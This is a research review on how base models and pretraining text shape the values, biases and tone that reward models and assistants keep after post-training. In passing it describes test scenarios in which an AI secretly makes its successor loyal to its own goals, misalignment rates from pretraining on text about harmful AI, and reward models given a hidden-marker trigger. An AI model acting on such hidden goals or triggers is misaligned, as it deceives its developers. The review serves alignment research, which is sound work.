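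This argument applies better to politeness than to content. A Hindi speaker whose business plan has a serious flaw needs to know about it as much as a Russian speaker does, even if Claude words the criticism more gently in Hindi. The content may differ too, because correcting details and asking for evidence are among the behaviours that distinguish English and Russian in Anthropic's results. Researchers could test this by giving Claude the same flawed plan in each language and having bilingual readers count the flaws it points out.

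Pourdavood sets out two views on the harder question of moral positions. A universalist would want Claude to apply the same principles of equality and personal freedom everywhere, while a pluralist would object that the same advice can have different consequences in Bangladesh and in Sweden. The two views overlap in practice, because Claude could tell a woman in either country that she has the right to leave her husband while giving different advice about money, safety and the law.

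Language is a poor guide to these circumstances. Arabic speakers live under many different legal systems, and someone who writes in Hindi may live in London. If Claude matched the average values of a language's speakers, it would also work against users who disagree with those values, and people who ask for advice about a family conflict may be especially likely to disagree. Claude could learn more by asking the user which country they live in and what they want.

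## Value differences that reward models take from their base models

Developers use reward models to steer post-training, but reward models are themselves built from language models that have already learned from human text, so they can retain the pretraining tendencies they are meant to correct. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found one such tendency when they had reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words like "love" higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based models ranked words like "freedom" higher.

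There is good evidence that the choice of starting model affects a reward model's scores. It is less certain that pretraining text causes the difference. Christian and colleagues also did not train an assistant to test whether it would pick up the same preference.

### How developers build a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually start with an assistant and remove its last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a probability for every token. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the replacement, a layer that outputs a single score. The rest of the model stays in place, with everything it learned in pretraining.

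The developers then train this model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. The usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 is better) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If they are 2 and 1, the probability is 73 percent. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability for the answers people preferred. Most pairs concern ordinary requests, and few compare love with freedom. A reward model's ranking of such words may therefore depend heavily on what it learned before training on preference data.

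Papers about reward models call the model that a reward model is trained from the "base model", even though it has usually already been post-trained. "Starting model" is less confusing.

Developers also have a practical reason to build the reward model and the assistant from the same family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same assistant. The assistant did much worse on standard tests when the reward model came from a different family, even if that reward model had scored well on their benchmark. But a reward model from the same family probably shares the assistant's inherited tendencies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar problem with style, in which a reward model can give an assistant inflated scores because it favours the phrasing of its own family.

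### Love and freedom

An earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000. Two of the models had the same developer and the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "freedom" highest.

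The 2026 study tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. It used two categories from psychology, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals and the ability to achieve them, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships with other people, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Experts compiled a list of words for each category. Unlike the word-happiness lists, these lists contain no ratings.

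Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the median ranks of agency and communion nouns. In the versions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency nouns higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion nouns lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

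These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than the Gemma-based ones did. This reversal is the best evidence that the difference has something to do with what the models treat as good or bad, because a simple word-frequency effect would raise a word's rank for both questions. Frequency could still produce a similar pattern on the first question alone. The 2025 study found that reward models give higher scores to common tokens, so a model might favour "freedom" because its training text used the word more often.

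The results for five moral categories were less consistent. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it was about the worst thing, the difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases. Ranking "obedience" higher as both the best and the worst thing does not show that a model values obedience, because the model may rank that word higher for any question of this kind.

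### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

If the reward models got this difference from their starting models, the starting models should show it too. Language models don't produce reward scores, so Christian and colleagues instead compared the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers. Each noun was a single token in both vocabularies.

Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing. Based on the published test statistics, the pattern accounts for about 17 percent of the variation that other factors leave unexplained in the pretrained models, and 22 percent in the instruction-tuned ones. Post-training by Google and Meta evidently had not removed the difference.

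The statistical tests treat the 54 prompts as independent, although they are close rewordings of two questions, with changes such as "the best thing ever" to "the greatest thing of all time". The tests show that the result holds across small changes of wording, but not that it would hold for other questions about values.

### The implicit reward formula

Two language models can also define a reward without anyone training a reward model. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting point changes the probability of each answer like this:

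new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shows that pretraining can affect the result twice, through the starting probabilities and through a reward model that learned from similar text.

Solving the formula for the reward gives the implicit reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

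r(x, y) = β × [log P₂(y | x) − log P₁(y | x)] + c(x)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two models assign to answer y after prompt x. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. An answer gets a high implicit reward if model 2 gives it a higher probability than model 1 does. The formula only describes how the two models differ, so it applies even if neither developer used such a reward.

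Suppose model 1 gives "love" a probability of 40 percent and "freedom" 5 percent, and model 2 gives "love" 10 percent and "freedom" 40 percent. With β = 1 and c = 0, the implicit reward for "love" is log(0.10 ÷ 0.40) = −1.39, and for "freedom" it is log(0.40 ÷ 0.05) = 2.08.

The formula has a practical flaw. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a billion in model 1 and one in a million in model 2, its implicit reward is 6.91, far above that of "freedom", although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference in log probabilities by the average of the two probabilities:

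weighted score = ½ × (P₁ + P₂) × (log P₂ − log P₁)

| Invented example | P₁ | P₂ | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "freedom" | 0.40 ÷ 8 = 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 | +0.47 |
| "love" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.35 |
| Meaningless token | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | +6.91 | +0.000003 |

They tested the weighted score on a version of Gemma they had trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those ten words received the ten highest scores.

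They then applied it to the real models, with Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2. Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, at +0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. The test used no word list, so the contrast between love and freedom was not built into it.

"Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This helps rule out model size as the cause of the original result, where three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

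The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is stronger in larger models. But the weighted score also depends on how certain a model is. If a larger Gemma model puts nearly all its probability on its top answer, the gap will grow even if it ranks the answers in the same order as a smaller model.

The implicit reward is better for describing how two models differ than for replacing a reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that reward models defined by a language model's own probabilities tend to generalise worse than those with a separate scoring layer, even when both are trained on the same data.

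### Training on the same preference data

The ten public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as in their starting models. To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. Every 1,000 steps, they saved each model and had it score its whole vocabulary.

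With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first saved version and narrowed over the next three. The Gemma-based model raised the rank of agency words such as "choice" and lowered that of "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained until the end. Training longer on the same pairs did not narrow the gap further, but using a larger set of pairs did.

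| Starting models | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains, but more data helps |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrows early, then stays |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely offset |
| Qwen compared with Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | More than 630,000 | Still large |

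Christian and colleagues chart the gaps but don't give a percentage for how much they shrank. They estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Which collection the pairs came from had little effect.

That estimate does not hold for every model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork. The reward models by Yang and colleagues also kept a large gap, despite having at least six times as much preference data. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which could also preserve its preferences, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would have remained after standard training on the same data.

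### Is pretraining text the cause?

Everything else in the experiments was the same, so they show that the starting model matters, but not which part of its history is responsible. Both starting models had already been post-trained by different companies, and Malik and colleagues found that abilities gained in post-training seem to carry over to reward models. The case for pretraining rests on the log probabilities of the pretrained versions, which Christian and colleagues measured for only one Llama and one Gemma model. Training reward models directly from those pretrained versions would be a stronger test.

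There is also some evidence that post-training can reverse a reward model's preference. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested whether reward models score the same problem differently when it is written in standard American English or African-American Vernacular English. Among reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average difference was 0.41 points in favour of standard English when the starting model was a pretrained Llama 8B, and 0.19 points in favour of the dialect after instruction tuning. Elle, who is also an author of the study on agency and communion, concludes that the pretrained model does not fix this bias permanently. Dialect preferences may be less stable than preferences between love and freedom.

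Even if the difference comes from pretraining, any of several decisions could have made "freedom" a more likely answer in one model family than in the other. Meta and Google chose different web pages, filters, mixtures of languages, vocabularies and model architectures, and they may also have used different amounts of synthetic text. The result is therefore equally compatible with a preference inherited from human text and with one that arose from how the developers selected and processed that text.

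Two main model families, with Qwen as an exploratory third, are too few to separate these causes. The four models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on different descriptions of AI would allow a better test. If researchers trained a reward model from each on the same preference pairs, any difference in how the reward models scored answers about AI would come from the pretraining data.

### Do word rankings predict how an assistant behaves?

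Christian and colleagues argue that the differences will affect assistants because training pushes an assistant towards the highest-scoring answers. This is plausible, but most conversations do not require a one-word answer, and the study included no assistants trained with these reward models. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which suggests the result is not limited to single tokens.

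A reward model's highest-scoring tokens can also differ from its average preferences over a word list. In the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on Skywork, the top five tokens for Llama included "LOVE" at the end of training, and the top five for Gemma were variants of "wonder", "sonder" and "possibility". The Qwen-based model favoured communion on average, but its top five included "Create", "Learning" and a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from software licences.

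Elle found that reward models' preferences for single words can differ from their preferences for longer texts. In the one-word test, ten reward models gave higher average scores to tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", than to tokens that occurred only in standard English. With complete reasoning problems, the preferred dialect depended on the task. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the one-word test varied the answer, while the longer test varied the wording of the problem and kept the answer the same. Still, the different results are a good reason not to treat a ranking of isolated words as a general preference.

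The closest evidence about assistants comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on two sets of preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a reward model, for each combination of model and dataset. The assistants then chose what a speaker would say to someone whose cake the speaker had privately given a rating, such as one star out of five. The options included indirect phrases such as "not amazing".

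The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each assistant gave to being informative and to being kind. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, whichever data and method the researchers used. Training on the same feedback changed these priorities in both models but did not make them converge, so the starting model had a lasting effect on complete assistants as well as on reward models.

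The results differed for one measure, which describes how the speaker wants to appear, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). With DPO, Qwen ended close to 1, while Llama was more balanced. With PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended at about 0.7. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten Christian and colleagues tested. This shared reward model may have pulled the different assistants towards the same style.

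An effect like this would carry a reward model's inherited tendencies into an assistant. However, ArmoRM had learned from parts of the same two datasets, so the shared value could come from human feedback rather than Llama's pretraining. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of the same assistant separately with two reward models that share preference data but start from different models.

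An assistant probably wouldn't adopt a reward model's preference in full. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) gave reward models a preference for an unusual style, such as a string of emoji, whenever a document contained a hidden marker. After reinforcement learning, the assistants showed a weaker form of this preference, but it was still strong enough to identify 67 percent of the affected assistants in one set of tests, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The marked examples made up only 1 percent of the training data, so a preference that affects many of a reward model's scores could have more influence.

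Reward models could help explain why post-training moved probability estimates in opposite directions in Llama and Qwen models, but none of these studies tested that. They also don't show that a reward model's base model affects positivity. "Love" and "freedom" are both pleasant words, so an assistant could shift from one to the other without sounding more or less cheerful.

Whether reward models inherit language gaps from their starting models is also untested. Both studies by Christian and colleagues used English prompts, because developers train reward models mainly on English data. The Chinese characters for "love" were among the 15 tokens that Gemma favoured most relative to Llama, which is a small hint that the preference for love extends beyond English. To test this, researchers could take reward models built from different starting models but trained on the same English preference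 pairs, and use them to score complete answers in Spanish and Chinese. If each reward model reproduced its starting model's language gap, post-training with it could preserve that gap in the assistant, even without preference data in Spanish or Chinese.

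## Experiments that change the pretraining text or swap the fine-tuning

Comparing released models rarely shows which training stage caused a tendency, but two kinds of experiment are more informative. Researchers can change part of the pretraining text and give every resulting model the same post-training, or they can fine-tune each of two base models on the data made for the other. In both kinds of experiment, some effects of the base model have survived fine-tuning. However, the tests mostly covered AI safety choices, refusals and reasoning errors, and the few results about losses and optimism do not clearly favour pretraining as the cause.

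### Pretraining on text about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on a lot of text about dangerous AI systems makes it act like one. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. For two of the models, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic news articles, research papers and film plots about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. For the third, filtered model, they removed the 9.3 percent of web documents that a blocklist had flagged and replaced them with other pages from the same collection. They trained the fourth model on unfiltered text with no synthetic documents added.

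The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the harmful action. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which are called the held-out scenarios.

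All versions then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives misalignment rates in percent for prompts that identified the model as an AI. It includes two extra versions trained on 500 million tokens of synthetic text in a short stage at the end of pretraining.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base | Post-trained | Held-out, base | Held-out, post-trained |
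|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI persisted after post-training. The model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.0 percent for the unfiltered model. When the assistant was also described in the prompt as "helpful, honest, and harmless", the rates were 9.3 and 33.5 percent. The same pattern appeared in held-out scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

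How much of the effect survived depends on which models are compared. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good AI throughout fell from 35.5 points to 28.6, so 81 percent of it survived. The gap between the models with bad and good AI throughout fell from 41.6 points to 14.4, so 35 percent survived. The lower figure is more trustworthy because those two models had equal amounts of synthetic text. The unfiltered model had none, and the researchers built it from an earlier project's checkpoint.

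The results for bad AI are harder to interpret. Choosing at random between two actions would produce the harmful one about half the time, so the base model's 50.8 percent may reflect no preference. The unfiltered model's 44.7 percent is also close to chance, and this model had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. The difference could also be due to chance, because they trained each version only once and their margins of error cover only changes in the wording and order of the answers.

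### When the text arrives

Documents about bad AI produced a clear preference for harmful actions only when they came late in pretraining. When they came at the very end, the base model chose harmful actions 73.5 percent of the time, and after post-training it still chose them more often than the unfiltered model did. Good documents at the end almost eliminated harmful choices in the base model, but some returned after post-training. Late text therefore had a larger immediate effect than earlier text, but post-training undid more of it.

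*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that, with ordinary text generation, models stayed safest after harmless fine-tuning if the safety material had started 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining rather than at the beginning.

Pretraining text can also have effects that appear only late in post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had processed 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or critiques of unsafe answers, and then gave all six the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copy trained on web pages refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests, and the copy trained on safety critiques refused 88.2 percent. DPO on general preference data then cut refusals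 by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy but only 24.0 in the safety copy.

The protection almost disappeared when the same amount of text followed a longer pretraining run. It was about 9 points after 49 billion tokens, 3 points after 504 billion and half a point after 4 trillion. The lasting effect seems specific to refusals, because when Lu and colleagues tested the copies for flattery and various personality traits and values, they found no difference that held up when they changed the scoring method.

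### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) avoided the expense of pretraining several models by swapping the fine-tuning data of two existing base models. OLMo-7B's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Google had fine-tuned T5-11B on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 kinds of language task. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, after cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2. The two models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other if fine-tuning data determines a model's biases, while the two OLMo models should resemble each other if the base model determines them.

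They trained twelve models, using three random seeds for each combination. The seeds change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added parameters. The repetition was necessary because a single run can show a bias in the wrong direction. On status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

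The tests covered 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In an anchoring test, a model might have to decide what share of its equipment to use for a new testing procedure. The biased version begins with the question of whether it intends to use more than 74 percent, and the neutral version leaves this out. The score compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the way people typically do.

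Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average 11 percent closer together than models with different bases (1.18 compared with 1.33). Sharing fine-tuning data brought models only 4 percent closer (1.24 compared with 1.28). The base model mattered more, but the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. This is useful support because the twelve main models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and might have changed the base models less than full fine-tuning would.

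"Pretraining" in this experiment covers every difference between the two base models, OLMo and T5, including architecture and size as well as training text. The biases were also mostly invisible before fine-tuning. On the three biases with reported base scores, neither base model scored above 0.09, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions reached 0.53 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. A simpler description is that the same fine-tuning affects different base models differently, whatever the reason.

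### Biases about good and bad outcomes

The average across 32 biases hides large differences between them. The table shows four, each averaged over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Optimism bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

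The framing effect, in which a "90% survival rate" sounds better than a "10% mortality rate", clearly follows the base model. Loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains, follows the fine-tuning data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six trained on Flan. But loss aversion was picked out of 32 biases, and OLMo's original fine-tuned version scored −0.02 despite its Tulu-2 training, so the result needs repeating. Negativity bias, or giving more weight to bad information, has the same pattern, but its scores varied so much between seeds that the averages mean little.

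Optimism bias, the bias closest to the optimism that Cho and Koshiyama tried to measure, was near zero in all four combinations, so the swap cannot show where optimism comes from. The experiment provides good evidence that base models shape some reasoning habits in models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, but almost no evidence that they shape positivity.

### Later work on the same question

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a different kind of bias, the tendency to give the same answer when many would do. When asked for a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B model answered "Monarch" all 30 times. It also chose the monarch in 93 percent of 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The researchers call a preference deep if it persists across such scenarios and shallow if it doesn't, as with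 the model's preference for 42 as a random number.

The pretrained model had deep biases on 9.8 percent of 4,442 prompts and the finished model on 12.6 percent, while shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. After SFT, the deepest biases matched the pretrained model's favourite answer 62.3 percent of the time, and the shallowest 20.7 percent. Vo and colleagues did not swap any data, but their result suggests a way to check where positivity comes from. Cheerfulness that appears only when someone asks a model directly for its outlook is more likely to come from post-training than cheerfulness that also appears in recipes, stories and business advice.

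They also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But deep biases started at 10.8 percent of prompts and shallow ones at 25.0 percent, so both fell by about two fifths.

Two studies of sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's view, show that the prompt format can easily change whether post-training appears to increase or reduce it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never followed misleading cues and that post-training made the corresponding internal pattern three to five times stronger. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), however, base models often gave in when the prompt was plain text, and post-training significantly reduced this in four of six models. In a chat format,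 four of the six base models could barely answer correctly even without a cue, and post-training then seemed to make giving in more common. A test of positivity would have the same problem if it used a format unfamiliar to the base model.

### How far the results apply to positivity

The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues described how AI systems behave, which was also the subject of their test. Cheerful human text, by contrast, is mostly about holidays, food and family. It could affect an assistant's tone only if it changed how the model writes in general and the assistant kept that style.

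Two smaller results from the same study make this less certain. The researchers inserted kind AI characters into old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and trained a model on these stories late in pretraining. The stories reduced harmful choices much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers also gave their base models a personality test covering extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the traits in the study closest to positivity, and the scores hardly differed between versions. So a model's choices in safety scenarios can change a lot without much change in its general temperament.

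Post-training may also affect tone more than it affected these choices. Every example conversation has a tone, but the safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with AI systems that seek power. The amount of SFT was not unusually small, at about 4 billion tokens or 0.7 percent of pretraining, close to the share in Apertus 1.5. But the models had no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. The released OLMo 3 7B, which did have reinforcement learning, had a misalignment rate of 13.6 percent with the same prompt and no added documents, almost as low as the model pretrained on text about good AI. Its pretraining also differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion taught late in base training weakened under post-training, by an amount that depended on the subject.

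Larger models and longer training runs could strengthen or weaken the effect of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, while Lu and colleagues found that a fixed amount of special text loses its influence in a longer run. A natural difference in positivity between languages would not be diluted this way, because it would run through all the text in a language, but it would also be much subtler than thousands of documents about a single decision.

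### An experiment for language gaps

To test inheritance directly, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text in language A, but give one of them more positive text in language B. They would measure tone in both languages before and after identical post-training.

The hard part is changing how positive the text is without changing anything else. Choosing cheerful pages would add travel reviews and remove war reporting, so researchers would have to choose among pages on the same topic, from similar sources and of similar length. They could have a language model rewrite the pages instead, but that model's assistant-like tone would then enter the pretraining text. Native speakers should check that the two collections differ in tone but are equally well written.

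The main result would be the share of the difference in language B that survives:

surviving share = (post-trained B₊ − post-trained B₋) ÷ (base B₊ − base B₋)

B₊ is the score in language B of the model with the more positive text, and B₋ is the score of the other model. Suppose B₊ and B₋ are 6.0 and 5.4 for the base models, and 7.0 and 6.8 after post-training. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, so the share is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. Inheritance predicts a share near 1, and uniform temperament predicts a share near 0.

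This design avoids the rating problem that makes Spanish and Chinese hard to compare. All four scores are in the same language, so if that language's raters use more of the scale than others do, both differences grow by the same factor and the share stays the same.

If the scores in language A also differ between the two models, tone has spread from one language to the other during pretraining. If the scores in both languages differ by the same amount, the model has learned a general tone from the text, and there is no language gap for post-training to preserve or remove. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with the languages reversed, since English might influence Korean more than the reverse.

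The post-training data should also vary. Each base model could be given two separate versions of post-training, one with conversations in both languages and one with English only. If the gap survived the English-only version but not the bilingual one, post-training could even out tone, but only in the languages it covers. Testing after SFT and again after DPO would catch hidden differences of the kind Lu and colleagues found.

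Tice and colleagues put the cost of each model at about $35,000, so two versions with three seeds each would cost around $210,000, plus extra for the second kind of post-training. Adding the altered text only at the end of pretraining would be much cheaper. But text added late had a larger effect on their base models, and more of that effect disappeared afterwards. The cheaper experiment could therefore misestimate how much of the effect survives when the text differs throughout pretraining.

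No published study appears to have done this experiment. Choenni and colleagues changed the language of further training and found that the models' answers about values shifted, but they did not change how positive the text was or add assistant training. In *Double Trouble* (2026), the closest pretraining experiment, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small models with the same architecture and recipe. Some were trained on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, French and Indonesian. They compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, such as white to red or individualism to collectivism.

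The second language changed the placement of the English concepts more than a change of random seed did, even when both models had processed the same amount of English. Text in one language can therefore affect how a model represents another, so the scores in language A need checking. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual combination only once and measured internal representations, not written answers. Their models have 310 million parameters and no post-training, and models that small may write too poorly for anyone to rate the tone of their answers.

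## Which step of post-training moves values

Models' positions on contested topics change most during SFT. Preference optimization usually changes them less, but it can have a large effect when the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in a consistent way, even if nobody would notice the difference in a single pair. Many models are already often sycophantic before post-training, but the questions on which they give in to users change a great deal afterwards. None of the studies behind these findings compares languages.

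### Measuring drift

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They saved copies of each model throughout SFT and preference optimization and gave every copy their 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" For each topic, the answers yield average probabilities of supporting, opposing and neutral stances, which add up to 1.

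The researchers describe changes with two measures:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a stage − its probability at the start

drift time = steps until the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value ÷ all steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95 percent confidence interval of that value. When Llama 3 3B went through SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the neutral stance on immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. The magnitude means that neutral answers became 38 percentage points more likely, while supporting and opposing answers together became 38 points less likely. The drift time means that in a run of 10,000 steps, the share of neutral answers would have been close to its peak by step 900.

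The same base model changed differently when the researchers fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks and answers. Neutral answers on immigration rose by only 0.01 and supporting ones by 0.15, so opposing answers fell by about 0.16. Across the other topics too, WildChat made models more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive. This contrast is better evidence for the influence of SFT than the speed of the change is, because training on either dataset made the base model answer questions, but only WildChat made it avoid taking sides.

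Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take a position, and the support to synthetic data, which tends to be too agreeable. If they are right, SFT passed on the habits of an earlier assistant. Those habits could have come from post-training, so finding that SFT moves values does not show where the values started.

### Why ordinary preference pairs change little

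After SFT, the researchers continued training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used collections of preference pairs. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability without comparing it with the starting model's. The table shows their reported drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback, in the order support / neutral / oppose.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
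|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues summarise the effect of preference optimization as "minimal to no value drift", which is too strong for some of their figures. SimPO made support on climate change 27 points more likely. On immigration, it made neutral answers 17 points less likely. If the table describes the same Llama model throughout, as the paper's text implies, that undid almost half of the increase from SFT on WildChat. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that preference optimization on common data tends to change positions less than SFT can.

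The proposed explanation is a small "value gap" between the two answers in a pair. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in the datasets often differed in style or tone but took similar positions. If both answers support immigration, a method that learns from the differences between them can learn little about which position to take on immigration.

To test this, the researchers built pairs with a large gap between the two answers. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the researchers labelled the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer. They then took Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat and trained it separately on each version.

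DPO now had a large effect, raising support on immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were preferred. The model moved towards opposition when the opposing answers were preferred, but did not adopt it as its main stance. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. With PPO, the model drifted further when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from its starting point. A value gap therefore isn't always enough to change a model's positions, because the training method must also allow the model to move away from its starting point.

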